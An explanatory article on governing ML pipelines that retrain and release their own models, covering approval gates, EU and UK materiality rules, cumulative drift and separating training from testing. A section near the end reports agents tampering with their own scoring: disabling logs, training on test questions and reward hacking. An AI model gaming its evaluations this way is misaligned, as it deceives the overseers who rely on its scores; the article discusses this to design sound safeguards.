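# Overseeing automated pipelines that retrain and replace their own models without humans

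## How a pipeline retrains and replaces its own models

A predictive model is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a loan. Engineers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, until the estimates fit the known outcomes of past cases. As conditions change, those cases become a poorer guide, and the model has to be trained again on newer data. A pipeline is software that repeatedly gathers data, trains a new model (the successor), tests it, puts it to work and retires the old one (the predecessor). Some pipelines run this whole cycle without asking a person to approve the replacement, so their owners have to find a way to keep control of what gets released.

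For example, a lender that offers personal loans uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, which means falling 90 days behind on payments within a year of borrowing. The model uses gradient boosting, a technique that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. A pipeline retrains the lender's model every week, producing 52 successors a year, each of which may be used to decide a week's applications.

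### Why firms automate the work

Pipelines retrain their models mainly because of drift. Drift can be a change in the data themselves, as when an advertising campaign brings a lender younger applicants, or in what the data imply, as when rising interest rates make applicants with the same income and debts more likely to default. Drift makes predictions less reliable, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this often happens without any explicit signal.

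Speed matters most when a model has to handle new items every day. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes the pipeline behind recommendations in Google's app store, Google Play. Thousands of new apps were joining the store every day at the time, and a model had trouble recommending apps that were missing from its training data.

Reviewing successors also takes staff time. Suppose a full review of one successor takes a specialist two weeks. For a single model retrained weekly, reviewing all 52 successors would take 104 weeks, which is more than two specialists can do in a year. Large UK banks reported a median of 39 uses of AI in the 2024 survey. If each use had one model and a pipeline retrained it weekly, a bank with 39 uses would have 2,028 successors a year to review.

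Careful checks around retraining may not always be worthwhile. Sadeghian and colleagues compared several policies for responding to drift on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly synthetic. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions, minus a penalty for every retraining, every alert to a person and every return to an earlier model (a rollback). Their own policy retrains only under strict conditions and tries out each successor before full release. It beat the common alternatives on only four streams, and only for certain ranges of the retraining penalty. When that penalty was low, policies that retrained often tended to score highest, though not by a statistically significant margin. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. However, the score weights all errors equally, whereas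 a lender usually loses far more on a borrower who defaults than on a good applicant it turned away. A lender may therefore have reason to want checks that lower this score.

### One cycle, step by step

The standard design owes much to TFX (TensorFlow Extended), the pipeline software that Baylor and colleagues built at Google. According to TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020), Google launched TFX in 2017, nearly a decade after an earlier in-house system called Sibyl, and by 2020 TFX had thousands of users inside Google's parent company and supported hundreds of products.

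A retraining cycle begins with a trigger. Before pipelines, a risk manager would ask the modelling team for a rebuild when losses ran above forecast or a review was due, whereas a pipeline applies a rule. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a design for scoring small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, starts a cycle either on a fixed schedule, such as yearly, when new labelled data arrive, or after an alert that the data or the model may have drifted. A label is the known outcome of a case, which for a lender is whether the borrower defaulted. Sadeghian and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which their system retrains only if a drift detector has fired, enough recent cases have labels, and the model in service has measurably got worse. If the detector fires but the other conditions fail, the system alerts a person instead of retraining.

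The lender's difficulty is the delay in getting labels. It can label a loan that goes well only after a full year, so the newest complete batch of training data is always a year old. By the time all the loans that one successor approved have labels, the pipeline has deployed 52 more successors.

Next the pipeline checks the data, which an analyst used to do by looking through tables and charts and asking colleagues about anything odd. TFX compares each batch with a schema, which specifies which fields must be present, what type of value each one holds, how many cases must have it and which values are acceptable. A mismatch can mean that the world has changed and the schema should be updated, as when "gig worker" first appears in the lender's employment field, or that the data are broken, as when incomes suddenly arrive in pence instead of pounds. TFX suggests a correction for each anomaly,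 but Baylor and colleagues left responsibility for the schema with the product team. A pipeline that accepted all its own suggestions would end up treating faults as normal. Broken data can also start the retraining cycle, because a detector that watches only the error rate may not distinguish corruption from real drift.

Modellers once judged how far back the training data should go, which variables to include and which algorithm to use. The pipeline repeats choices that people wrote into its configuration. The lender's pipeline might use the latest three years of labelled loans, the same 60 variables and the same algorithm every week. The decision trees still come out differently each time, and a variable that hardly mattered last week may matter a lot this week. Google Play had hundreds of billions of training examples, and training from scratch could take several days, so its pipeline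 started each new model with some of the previous model's parameters, which engineers call warm-starting. This saves a lot of computing, but it may also pass on the previous model's faults and so contribute to a slow decline over many generations.

The successor then comes to the gate, an automatic test that it must pass before release. This is the step at which a validation team used to write a report and a committee used to vote. The gate relies on a holdout, a set of labelled cases that the pipeline keeps out of training, so that a successor cannot score well merely by having memorised the answers. TFX compares the successor's quality with a fixed threshold and also with a baseline, such as the model in production. For the lender, a suitable measure would be the AUC: the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who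 repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With invented but plausible numbers, the pipeline releases the successor only if

AUC(successor) ≥ 0.75 and AUC(successor) ≥ AUC(predecessor) − 0.005.

If the predecessor scores 0.781, a successor that scores 0.778 goes into service, but one that scores 0.774 does not, even though it clears the fixed threshold. TFX also checks that the successor loads and runs without crashing. If a successor fails any check, the predecessor stays in service and the team gets an alert.

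People still choose those numbers, and Baylor and colleagues found the choice awkward. Tight thresholds produce so many alerts that staff begin to ignore them, while loose ones let unexpected changes through. In their experience, loose thresholds caught most bugs because most bugs had dramatic effects, but they acknowledged that they may not have noticed subtler ones. A gate can also miss flaws in the data it uses for testing. Suppose the lender's table includes a field that staff fill in only after a borrower misses a payment. The successor will look excellent on the holdout, which contains the same field, and then do badly on new applicants, for whom the field is empty. Someone reading the list of variables might well have caught the problem.

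In the past, an IT team released an approved model by installing it on an agreed date. In the *AI-BAAM* design, a successor that outperforms the production model goes automatically into a registry. The software then packages it and releases it in stages, giving it a small fraction of live traffic before the full switch.

Retiring a model also used to require a decision, because somebody had to confirm that nothing else depended on it. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) describes a design for industrial equipment in which releasing a new model retires the old one. The software stops the container running the old model and relaunches it with the new model inside. People take part in that retraining loop by supplying labels.

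### Online learning and redesign

The lender's pipeline makes a separate successor each week, which staff can test, compare with its predecessor and remove if necessary. In continuous online learning, the model changes a little with each labelled case, for instance by growing a new branch on a decision tree, so there is no distinct successor for a gate to stop. Sadeghian and colleagues observe that such methods have no mechanism for detecting that an update made the model worse and reversing it. An operator can create distinct versions by saving a copy every night and testing the copies, but an untested model still handles the cases in between.

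Other pipelines change the model's design as well as its parameters. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which agents built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, do this work. One agent runs about every five minutes. It proposes changes, typically about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand, starts training jobs and scores the results on stored data. A second agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, picks which ones to test on real users and ends experiments that look unpromising. Both agents use a shared journal of past configurations and their results. The system has led to several launches in production.

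Some of the agents' proposals change the training algorithm or the structure of the network. These don't change how error is measured, so a lower error on stored data indicates a better fit. Other proposals change the reward, the formula that defines the model's objective, so errors from before and after the change can't be compared. Wang and colleagues therefore score those candidates on separate measures that do not depend on the training error. The equivalent at the lender would be an agent that redefined default as 60 days behind instead of 90. Later models could then post better scores every week while no longer predicting the 90-day defaults the lender had asked for.

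A stated goal of *EvoRec* (2026), a research framework for recommender systems, is "human-free operation" of the entire pipeline. Agents' redesigns are still mostly modest. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents a leading recommendation algorithm, one GPU and 12 hours on each of six tasks. The agents consistently improved on the baseline in five of them, with an average gain of 16.1%, but they rarely changed the core algorithm, and most of the improvement came from engineering refinements around it.

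### How much people still decide

Two lenders could run the same weekly cycle but leave very different amounts of it to people. The table lists four degrees of autonomy, with illustrative review intervals.

| Degree | What happens to a successor that passes the gate | Human decisions in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | It waits until a person signs it off | 52 |
| Veto | It enters service after a set time, say 48 hours, unless a person stops it | Up to 52, all optional |
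| Later review | It enters service at once, and people examine past releases every quarter | 4, each covering 13 successors |
| Pipeline review | It enters service at once, and people examine only the pipeline's rules, code and records once a year | 1, covering no successor individually |

Requiring approval and allowing a veto work similarly while somebody is paying attention, but in a week when everyone is away, a pipeline that needs approval keeps the old model, while one that allows a veto releases the new one. Reviewing a model after release can reveal that it is bad but can't undo the loans it has already made. Under pipeline review, oversight depends almost entirely on how well the automated checks catch bad models before release. Google Play's pipeline, as Baylor and colleagues describe it, came close to pipeline review. It released new models that passed its checks and alerted the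 team to those that failed.

Few financial firms report using fully autonomous AI agents. The newest figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 firms. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Forty-six percent had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

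Those figures describe what AI systems do, which is independent of how they update. A model that retrains itself weekly may only advise a loan officer, for example. The closest figure for updating comes from the 2024 survey of 118 firms, in which "automation with dynamic models" made up 2% of AI uses and fully autonomous decision-making another 2%. The two surveys do not give a trend, because the 2024 percentages count uses and the 2026 ones count firms.

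### What goes when approval goes

An approver could do more than compare two scores. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the model-risk rules that Canada's banking supervisor will apply from May 2027, gives a reviewer responsibility for a model's inputs, method and assumptions as well as its performance. The lender's gate covers only performance, and nobody asks each week why the successor now relies so heavily on postcodes, or whether the lender could explain that to a customer it had refused.

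Approval also limited how many models and applicants a mistake could affect. If the lender handles 2,000 applications a week, a pipeline fault that lasts four weeks affects four successor models and 8,000 applicants.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop. They have a point, since an employee who approves 52 nearly identical successor models a year will probably stop checking them closely. But without that approval step, accountability depends on people noticing problems afterwards. In the 2026 survey, only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles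 or standards.

A firm cannot assume that its teams will add an automatic check to replace the human approver. When Google first built automatic validation into TFX, no product team asked for it, and few turned it on after learning what it did. It needed extra configuration and computing, didn't directly improve a model, and could leave an old model in service. Teams became eager to use it after they had a production failure that it would have prevented, and Baylor and colleagues planned to turn it on by default.

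## Deciding which changes need approval

A lender that cannot review 52 successors a year may still be able to review two or three, if it can pick the right ones. The usual method is a written rule that sorts changes into three classes. The pipeline releases a *free* change as soon as it passes the gate, and records it. For a *notify* change, the pipeline also sends a notice to the people responsible, either before release, so they have time to object, or afterwards. An *approve* change waits until someone with the authority to refuse it agrees. Regulators call a change "material" if it is large enough, under a stated rule, to need fresh testing or approval, and most of the difficulty is in writing that rule.

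### Size, kind and scope

The obvious criterion is how far the model's outputs move. The lender can measure this by scoring the same 10,000 recent applications with the old model and the new one. If it used different applications for each, a change in who applies could look like a change in the model. The lender should also count the decisions that flip between yes and no, because an average can hide them. If the new model raises its estimates for half the applicants and lowers them equally for the other half, the average stays the same even if thousands of decisions change.

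Some changes hardly affect today's outputs but still deserve a review, so most approval rules also depend on the kind of change. Refitting the model to newer data with the same variables is usually the mildest kind. Adding a variable, changing the algorithm, buying data from a new supplier and redefining what the model predicts all alter something that reviewers relied on when they approved the model. For example, a new credit bureau's scores may closely match the old one's this month but diverge in the next recession.

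The remaining criterion is scope. If the lender starts using its personal-loan model for car loans, the parameters stay the same and a comparison of old and new outputs will show no difference, but its predictions may be wrong for car buyers.

The table gives a rule the lender might adopt, and its thresholds are invented. If different rows put a change in different classes, the strictest class applies.

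| Criterion | Free | Notify | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average estimated default rate | Under 2% | 2% to 5% | 5% or more |
| Decisions that flip | Under 1% | 1% to 3% | 3% or more |
| Kind of change | Newer data, same variables | Variable added or dropped | New algorithm, data supplier or definition of default |
| Scope of use | Same product and customers | Fewer products or customers | New product or customer group |

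### The EU rule for banks' credit-risk models

European banking law has the most detailed rule of this type. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans, if their supervisor permits it. The models' estimates feed into the bank's risk-weighted exposures, roughly its lending with riskier loans counted more heavily, and capital requirements rise and fall with that total. A bank therefore benefits when a new model rates its borrowers as safer, which is why EU law requires it to get permission for material changes.

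The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, has rewritten the definition of "material" in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*, a final report dated 30 March 2026. The new version keeps three classes of change, and even the lightest requires a notice to the supervisor.

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposures | Kind of change or scope |
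|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | 1.5% or more across the whole bank, or 15% or more within the rating system | Fundamental redesign, fundamental change to the definition of default, use on loans that the model's data do not represent |
| Notify at least two months ahead | 5% or more within the rating system | New or reweighted variables, many refits on new data, weaker validation tests, narrower use |
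| Notify afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller | All other changes |

A rating system is a model together with the data, methods and controls around it, usually for one type of loan. For an EU parent company, "the whole bank" means the consolidated group. The bank measures the fall on its most recent data, using the same loans and the same date for the figures before and after the change. If the bank cannot calculate the effect precisely, it may estimate it from a representative sample.

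Suppose a bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted exposures, including €2 billion of personal loans, and a successor model lowers the personal-loan figure by 12%. The bank's total falls by €240 million, or 0.6%, so the bank must give two months' notice. During those months the supervisor can object and reclassify the change as material. If personal loans made up €10 billion of the total, the same 12% reduction would lower the total by €1.2 billion, or 3%, and the bank would need approval.

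Only falls count towards these thresholds. A successor that raised the figure by 30% would not need approval on grounds of size, since the bank would end up holding more capital. But that successor could also turn away many more applicants. A lender that wants to protect applicants as well as its own solvency should count rises too.

#### What is always material

Some changes need approval however little they move the total:

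- The bank switches between its own data, external data and data pooled with other banks when it decides which variables matter and how much.
- It switches between sorting borrowers into risk grades and giving each borrower a direct estimate.
- It fundamentally changes the model's complexity or its reliance on human judgement. The EBA distinguishes simple linear models, simple non-linear models and more complex ones such as random forests or neural networks.
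- The new model fundamentally changes the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades. The bank chooses how to measure this and where to set the limit.
- It replaces certain core methods for estimating losses, for instance by estimating losses in a recession from a formula instead of from recorded losses.
- It changes whether default on a retail loan applies to that loan or to the borrower as a whole, or it significantly changes which cases count as defaults.

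The complexity test puts random forests and neural networks in the same category, so swapping one for the other might not be material under that test alone, although it could still change the ranking.

For the definition of default, the bank divides the number of cases whose status changes by the number of defaults before the change. Suppose an agent at the lender moved the cut-off from 90 days behind to 60. If 400 past loans counted as defaults before the change and 120 more did afterwards, the ratio would be 120/400, or 30%. The bank also sets its own limit for this ratio, which leaves much to its judgement.

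A bank needs approval to use a model on additional loans unless it can show that the model's data represent them. Even if it can, it needs approval when the added loans' risk-weighted exposures are at least 15% of the existing ones, or when the extension lowers the whole bank's risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5%. For example, a bank using a model on personal loans with risk-weighted exposures of €2 billion could not add car loans with exposures of €350 million without approval, because the addition is 17.5% of the existing amount.

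The EBA considered making approval depend on the size of a change alone. It estimated that this would have exempted about 70% of the previous three years' material changes from approval, which it thought too many. It was particularly concerned about changes in how a model separates good borrowers from bad, because the effect of such changes may show up only at a different stage of the business cycle. It also rejected lower thresholds, which would mostly have caught changes that supervisors had never treated as material.

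The new list is still much shorter than the current one. Under the 2014 regulation now in force, banks could need approval to add a variable or recalibrate after a data clean-up, even when the effect was small. The EBA (2026) says in a press release that these applications took up so much of supervisors' time that banks faced long waits to fix known faults, and that the European Central Bank is simplifying its own approvals in parallel.

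The Commission does not appear to have adopted the new standard yet. The EBA sent it the draft on 30 March, according to the Council of the European Union's cover note *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In June the status page for the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality* still listed the draft as "Not yet applicable", and no report of adoption had appeared by early December. Until the Commission acts, the 2014 regulation applies.

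#### Several changes at once

A bank could avoid any threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, so the draft requires it to combine changes to the same rating system before measuring them if it makes them at the same time or they are of the same nature. Suppose a bank revises how it estimates recoveries from collateral, first for houses, then for offices, then for vehicles, and each step lowers risk-weighted exposures in that system by 6%. Each step alone would need only advance notice, but together they lower exposures by about 17% (1 − 0.94³), which needs approval. The bank may split work that takes more than a year if that makes implementation more efficient, but it must notify the supervisor of its plan.

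When one change affects several rating systems, the EBA's draft has the bank measure the effect on each system separately, even against the threshold for the whole bank. A new method that cut the bank's total by 1% through each of three systems would lower it by 3%, but might not reach the 1.5% threshold in any single calculation. The EBA chose this approach partly to reduce the burden on banks.

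When a bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the strictest one that might apply. It must also explain its choice, and someone independent within the bank must have reviewed the explanation. A pipeline can follow the same principle. Its code can calculate each successor's class, but if the calculation fails or a required field is missing, the successor should wait for approval.

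#### What the rule would mean for weekly retraining

Under the draft, recalibration counts as a change to the rating system even when its only purpose is to add newer data. Scoring this week's applicants with last week's model does not count. A bank that adds the latest data once a year can generally notify its supervisor afterwards, but refits that go "beyond the annual inclusion of the latest observations" need two months' advance notice. As written, this covers weekly updates, though it may be aimed mainly at banks that add older years of data. Retraining a boosted-tree model also changes the weight of its variables, which separately requires advance notice.

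If the lender were a bank using its weekly retrained model to calculate capital requirements, it would therefore have to send 52 notices a year. Each replacement would be at least two months old when it entered service, with eight or nine newer ones waiting behind it. The corresponding rule for market-risk models requires only four weeks' notice of non-material changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025). Either delay would defeat much of the purpose of retraining weekly.

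### Trading algorithms that retrain every night

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates national market supervisors. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, issued on 26 February 2026, defines a change as material if it "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of a firm's algorithm, trading system or strategy. The definition sets no numerical threshold. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change, then retest the algorithm.

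According to the briefing, it would also be good practice to consider retesting after changes such as new decision rules, new order types, use in new markets, a replacement data feed or altered risk controls, such as the switch that halts trading. The briefing also includes "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among these changes.

Read literally, the definition makes every retraining a material change, because new parameters may alter the algorithm's behaviour, and there would be no reason to retrain if they could not. An algorithm that retrains every night would need about 250 rounds of testing and 250 approvals a year, one for each trading day. A firm with 40 such algorithms would need about 10,000 of each. At 15 minutes per approval, which is hardly enough to find a subtle fault, the approvals alone would take about 2,500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in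 a year.

The rest of the briefing points to a milder reading, in which not every retraining is a material change. ESMA suggests that firms *consider* retesting, which would be compulsory if every retraining were material. It also warns that small changes from recalibration could build up into a material change, which makes sense only if a single recalibration can be immaterial. And it accepts that firms doing less complex trading may need less testing. A reasonable firm might therefore run automatic tests every night, record the results and ask a person to approve a new version only when the outputs cross a threshold. But it would have to set that threshold itself and be ready to defend it. The briefing interprets binding EU rules but is not itself binding.

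ESMA also noticed that firms disagree about what counts as one strategy. Some treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. If a firm defines a strategy very broadly, a drastic change to how it trades one share may look immaterial. If it divides its trading into thousands of strategies, it can make the same adjustment to all of them without any one change looking material. A materiality rule therefore needs to define the unit being assessed as well as the threshold.

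### How the UK dropped automatic re-testing

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, at first proposed a more mechanical approach. Its June 2022 draft, *Model risk management principle for banks*, dealt separately with models whose parameters a computer recalculates over time. It called for banks to recalculate these models' performance tests automatically at every calibration. Another clause required testing after any material change.

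The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) reports that some respondents objected that recalculating every test would take a great deal of computing and might not be practical for all types of model, such as those used for algorithmic trading and other pricing. The strength of that objection depends on the model. The lender retrains once a week, and scoring a few thousand holdout cases takes seconds, so it could easily do what the draft proposed. A bank that recalibrates a pricing model whenever the market moves, and tests it with lengthy simulations, might not finish one set of tests before the next was due.

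The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) removed the separate clause and merged its subject into the clause on material changes. Under the final text, published in May 2023 as *Model risk management principles for banks*, firms should test material changes, "including material changes over a period of time in dynamic models". Dynamic models can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change by themselves in response to new inputs. These changes include automatic changes to hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the number of trees, as well as to ordinary parameters. The test must compare the outputs before and after the change with what actually happened.

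The PRA dropped the test at every recalibration, but firms must still manage the risk that a series of immaterial recalibrations adds up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA used almost the same wording three years later. Neither regulator set a numerical threshold, and the PRA expects each firm to write its own materiality criteria.

The principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 for firms with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Risk.net's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI* described them as requiring banks to rerun performance tests on models that recalibrate dynamically. That goes further than the final text, which requires testing only once the changes, singly or together, are material.

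The final version suits a pipeline better than the draft in one respect. Recalculating performance at each calibration shows whether the latest model works acceptably, but does not by itself show how far it has moved from the model people approved. Over many updates, the model can move far from the approved one even if each version is acceptable.

### How small changes add up

Suppose each of the lender's successors raises the average estimated default rate by 0.2%, relative to its predecessor. The cause might be a data feed in which more and more incomes are missing. Under the lender's table, a shift of less than 2% is free, so the pipeline releases every successor without telling anyone. After 52 weeks the estimates have grown by a factor of

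1.002⁵² ≈ 1.109,

or about 11%. An average estimate of 4.00% has become 4.44%, which is more than twice the shift that would have required approval had it come in one step. If the estimates fell by 0.2% a week instead, they would be about 10% lower after a year, and the lender would be accepting riskier borrowers without having decided to.

Tightening the weekly threshold is a poor remedy. To catch a 0.2% shift, the lender would have to set the limit so low that ordinary variation between training runs would trigger it in most weeks.

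A better remedy is to compare every successor with both its predecessor, to detect sudden jumps, and the reference model, to detect slow movement. The reference model is the last version that people reviewed and approved in full. In the example, the total shift passes 2% in week 10, when the pipeline sends a notice, and 5% in week 25, when the next successor has to wait for approval. If the reviewers accept that successor, it becomes the new reference model, and the next review falls in week 50. Each review takes a specialist two weeks, so the lender needs four weeks of specialist time a year instead of the 104 needed to review every successor.

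The EU rule has a similar effect, because a bank has to add together changes of the same nature. The article on bundling does not set a date from which a bank that recalibrates continually should start adding, but the last approved version is the natural starting point.

The lender has to keep the reference model usable for this comparison, along with the software and data fields the model needs. It also has to refresh the applications it uses to compare the models, since last year's applicants may no longer resemble this year's. The comparison measures only how much the outputs change. Accuracy can also drop slightly with each successor, so the gate has to measure that separately.

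#### The cost in false alarms

Sometimes a successor's outputs should differ from the current model's. If rising interest rates push up the true default rate by 6%, a good successor will raise its estimates by 6% too, and the pipeline will hold it back for approval. Reviewers will find nothing wrong, but until they finish, the older model will stay in service and underestimate the risk, and the pipeline will hold back every new successor too.

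How often this happens depends on how much the true default rate moves. Suppose it moves randomly from week to week, with no lasting direction, and the successors follow it correctly, so that every alarm is false. The table gives the approximate chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the typical weekly movement (the standard deviation) is 0.5% or 1% of the current rate. The last column gives the week in which the same threshold would detect the steady 0.2% shift.

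| Threshold against the reference model | Chance of a false alarm, 0.5% weekly movement | Chance of a false alarm, 1% weekly movement | Steady shift caught in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 84% | Week 25 |
| 10% | 1% | 28% | Week 48 |

Doubling the threshold prevents most false alarms in the calmer case, but the lender then takes almost a year to notice the faulty data feed. More detailed checks make false alarms more likely. If the lender applied the 5% threshold separately to ten groups of customers, and each group's default rate wandered independently by about 0.5% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 96%.

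The lender can resolve alarms faster by looking at evidence that arrives before the full one-year labels. If estimates have risen by 6% and the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment has risen by about as much, the successor is probably following a real change. If that share has not changed, the data feed deserves a closer look. This evidence is only suggestive, because a borrower can miss one payment and never default.

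The reference model should change only after people have carried out a full review. If the pipeline updated it on a schedule, say every quarter, there would be fewer alarms, but the steady shift would go undetected. That shift adds up to only 2.6% in 13 weeks, so it would never reach the 5% threshold before the comparison started again from zero, and the estimates would still rise by 11% a year.

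## Fixing what the pipeline may not change

Comparing successors with the reference model is useful only if the pipeline cannot replace the reference model, raise the threshold or pick easier applications for the comparison. Every other check can be undermined in the same way. Before the lender lets successors enter service without approval, it has to decide which data, settings and accounts only people may change, and make sure the pipeline's software cannot write to them.

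### What to keep out of reach

| What stays fixed | What could go wrong if the pipeline could write to it | How the lender separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An agent changes the definition of default, and later models score well on the wrong task | The risk team owns the definition, and the training code can only read it |
| Test data and thresholds | A script that deletes incomplete records also deletes the hardest test cases, so scores rise | The validation team runs the gate from its own account, which the training code cannot open |
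| Permissions | The pipeline gives itself access to everything else in this table | The security team grants access, and no pipeline account can |
| Monitoring and logs | A faulty release overwrites the record of which model decided which applications | The pipeline can add entries but cannot edit or delete them |
| Hard limits | A model that underestimates risk comes with a higher cap on daily lending | A separate program checks each decision after the model makes it |
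| Stop switch | An automatic restart brings back a model that staff have just turned off | Only a named employee can restart the system |

A hard limit is a restriction that neither the model nor its operator can override alone. The lender might set a hard limit of £3 million in new loans a day.

A pipeline that just refits decision trees will break these restrictions only by accident, for example when a cleaning script runs on a table it shouldn't. These accidents can go unnoticed for a long time if they inflate the scores, because people rarely investigate good results.

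### Agents that interfered with their own scoring

Pipelines in which AI agents redesign the model carry a further risk, because an agent assigned to raise a test score can sometimes do so most easily by tampering with the test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to fix a fault that made it sometimes report running software tools that it had not run. One version got a perfect score by disabling the logging that the scoring depended on, although its instructions prohibited this. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

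*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a retraining pipeline. It gives an agent a small language model, one GPU and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular test. Some agents trained the model on the test questions. Others submitted a model that somebody else had already trained.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its runs on AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose mainly because the model could see the complete scoring code in the research tasks. The rates may be quite different for current models, but they suggest that an agent should not be able to read the gate's code, even if it cannot change it.

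### Building the separation

The lender can separate training from testing by giving each its own account and letting only the gate authorise a release:

1. The training account builds the successor and puts it in a submissions folder. It has no access to the holdout.
2. The gate account copies the successor, scores it on the holdout and compares the results with the stored thresholds.
3. If the successor passes, the gate calculates a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The gate signs this fingerprint with a secret key.
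4. The server that decides applications recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If they do not match, the predecessor stays in service.

A fault in the training account can still produce a bad successor, but it cannot loosen or bypass the test. The gate should return little more than a pass or a fail, because detailed results would let the pipeline gradually fit its models to the holdout.

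Signatures can protect the thresholds and limits too. The risk team and the validation team both sign each new settings file, and the gate runs only if the file has both signatures. Each file also needs a version number that can only go up. Otherwise a script could restore last year's looser settings, which still carry two valid signatures.

The holdout is harder to isolate, because it needs newly labelled loans every week and the pipeline gathers the data. If one program prepares both the training and test data, a mistake in it will affect both, and the gate will not detect it. The lender can avoid this by having the validation team take its labels directly from the payments ledger.

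Separate accounts also achieve little if one engineer has administrator rights over all of them. EU rules require trading firms to know who has critical access to their systems, limit the number of these people and monitor what they do. A lender with three engineers may not manage a complete separation, but it can at least automatically notify someone outside the team of every change to a protected setting.

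### Limits on trading algorithms

Trading firms have the most experience with such restrictions, because an algorithm can send hundreds of orders before a trader has read the first alert. The main EU rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (usually called RTS 6), require a firm to run every order through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks made before the order reaches an exchange. The table applies these controls to a share that trades at €20, with invented limits.

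| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Below €19 or above €21 |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much | Over €500,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares | Over 25,000 shares |
| Message limit | Prevents a flood of new, changed and cancelled orders | Over 100 a second |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times | 50 runs |

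Limits on value and volume fail in different circumstances, so neither is redundant. If a faulty data feed gives the price of a €20 share as €2, an order for 200,000 shares will appear to be worth €400,000 instead of €4 million. It will pass the value check, but the volume check will block it.

Firms usually split a large order into small ones, which creates another gap. Suppose an algorithm has to sell 20,000 shares in 20 lots of 1,000, but gets stuck in a loop and keeps selling. Each lot is well within the limits. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each lot and the running total.

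These controls suit a model that retrains itself because they don't depend on how it reaches its decisions. A price collar, for example, works the same way on tonight's version as on yesterday's. But these controls catch only extreme behaviour. If the lender's new model accepts slightly too many risky borrowers, every loan may still be of normal size and the day's total may stay below £3 million.

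After a throttle disables a trading system, only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. The lender could apply the same rule to releases, with a counter that blocks new successors after the thirteenth until an employee resets it. This would guarantee that a person looks at the pipeline about once a quarter, even if no other alarm goes off.

#### The kill function and the test environment

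RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who control the function. A firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, which may require another way to manage the positions the algorithm leaves behind.

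A kill function does not undo trades that have already gone through. The lender's version could hold back loans that a faulty model had approved but the lender had not yet paid out, if the log recorded which model approved each one. The lender would also need another way to decide new applications in the meantime, such as the reference model or a loan officer. If another company runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the trading firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

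Firms must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the one where it trades, to check that it behaves as intended. The live environment includes market data, databases and risk controls, so a test run outside it cannot send real orders or alter the limits on real orders. Once a year, a firm must also check that its controls still work under twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

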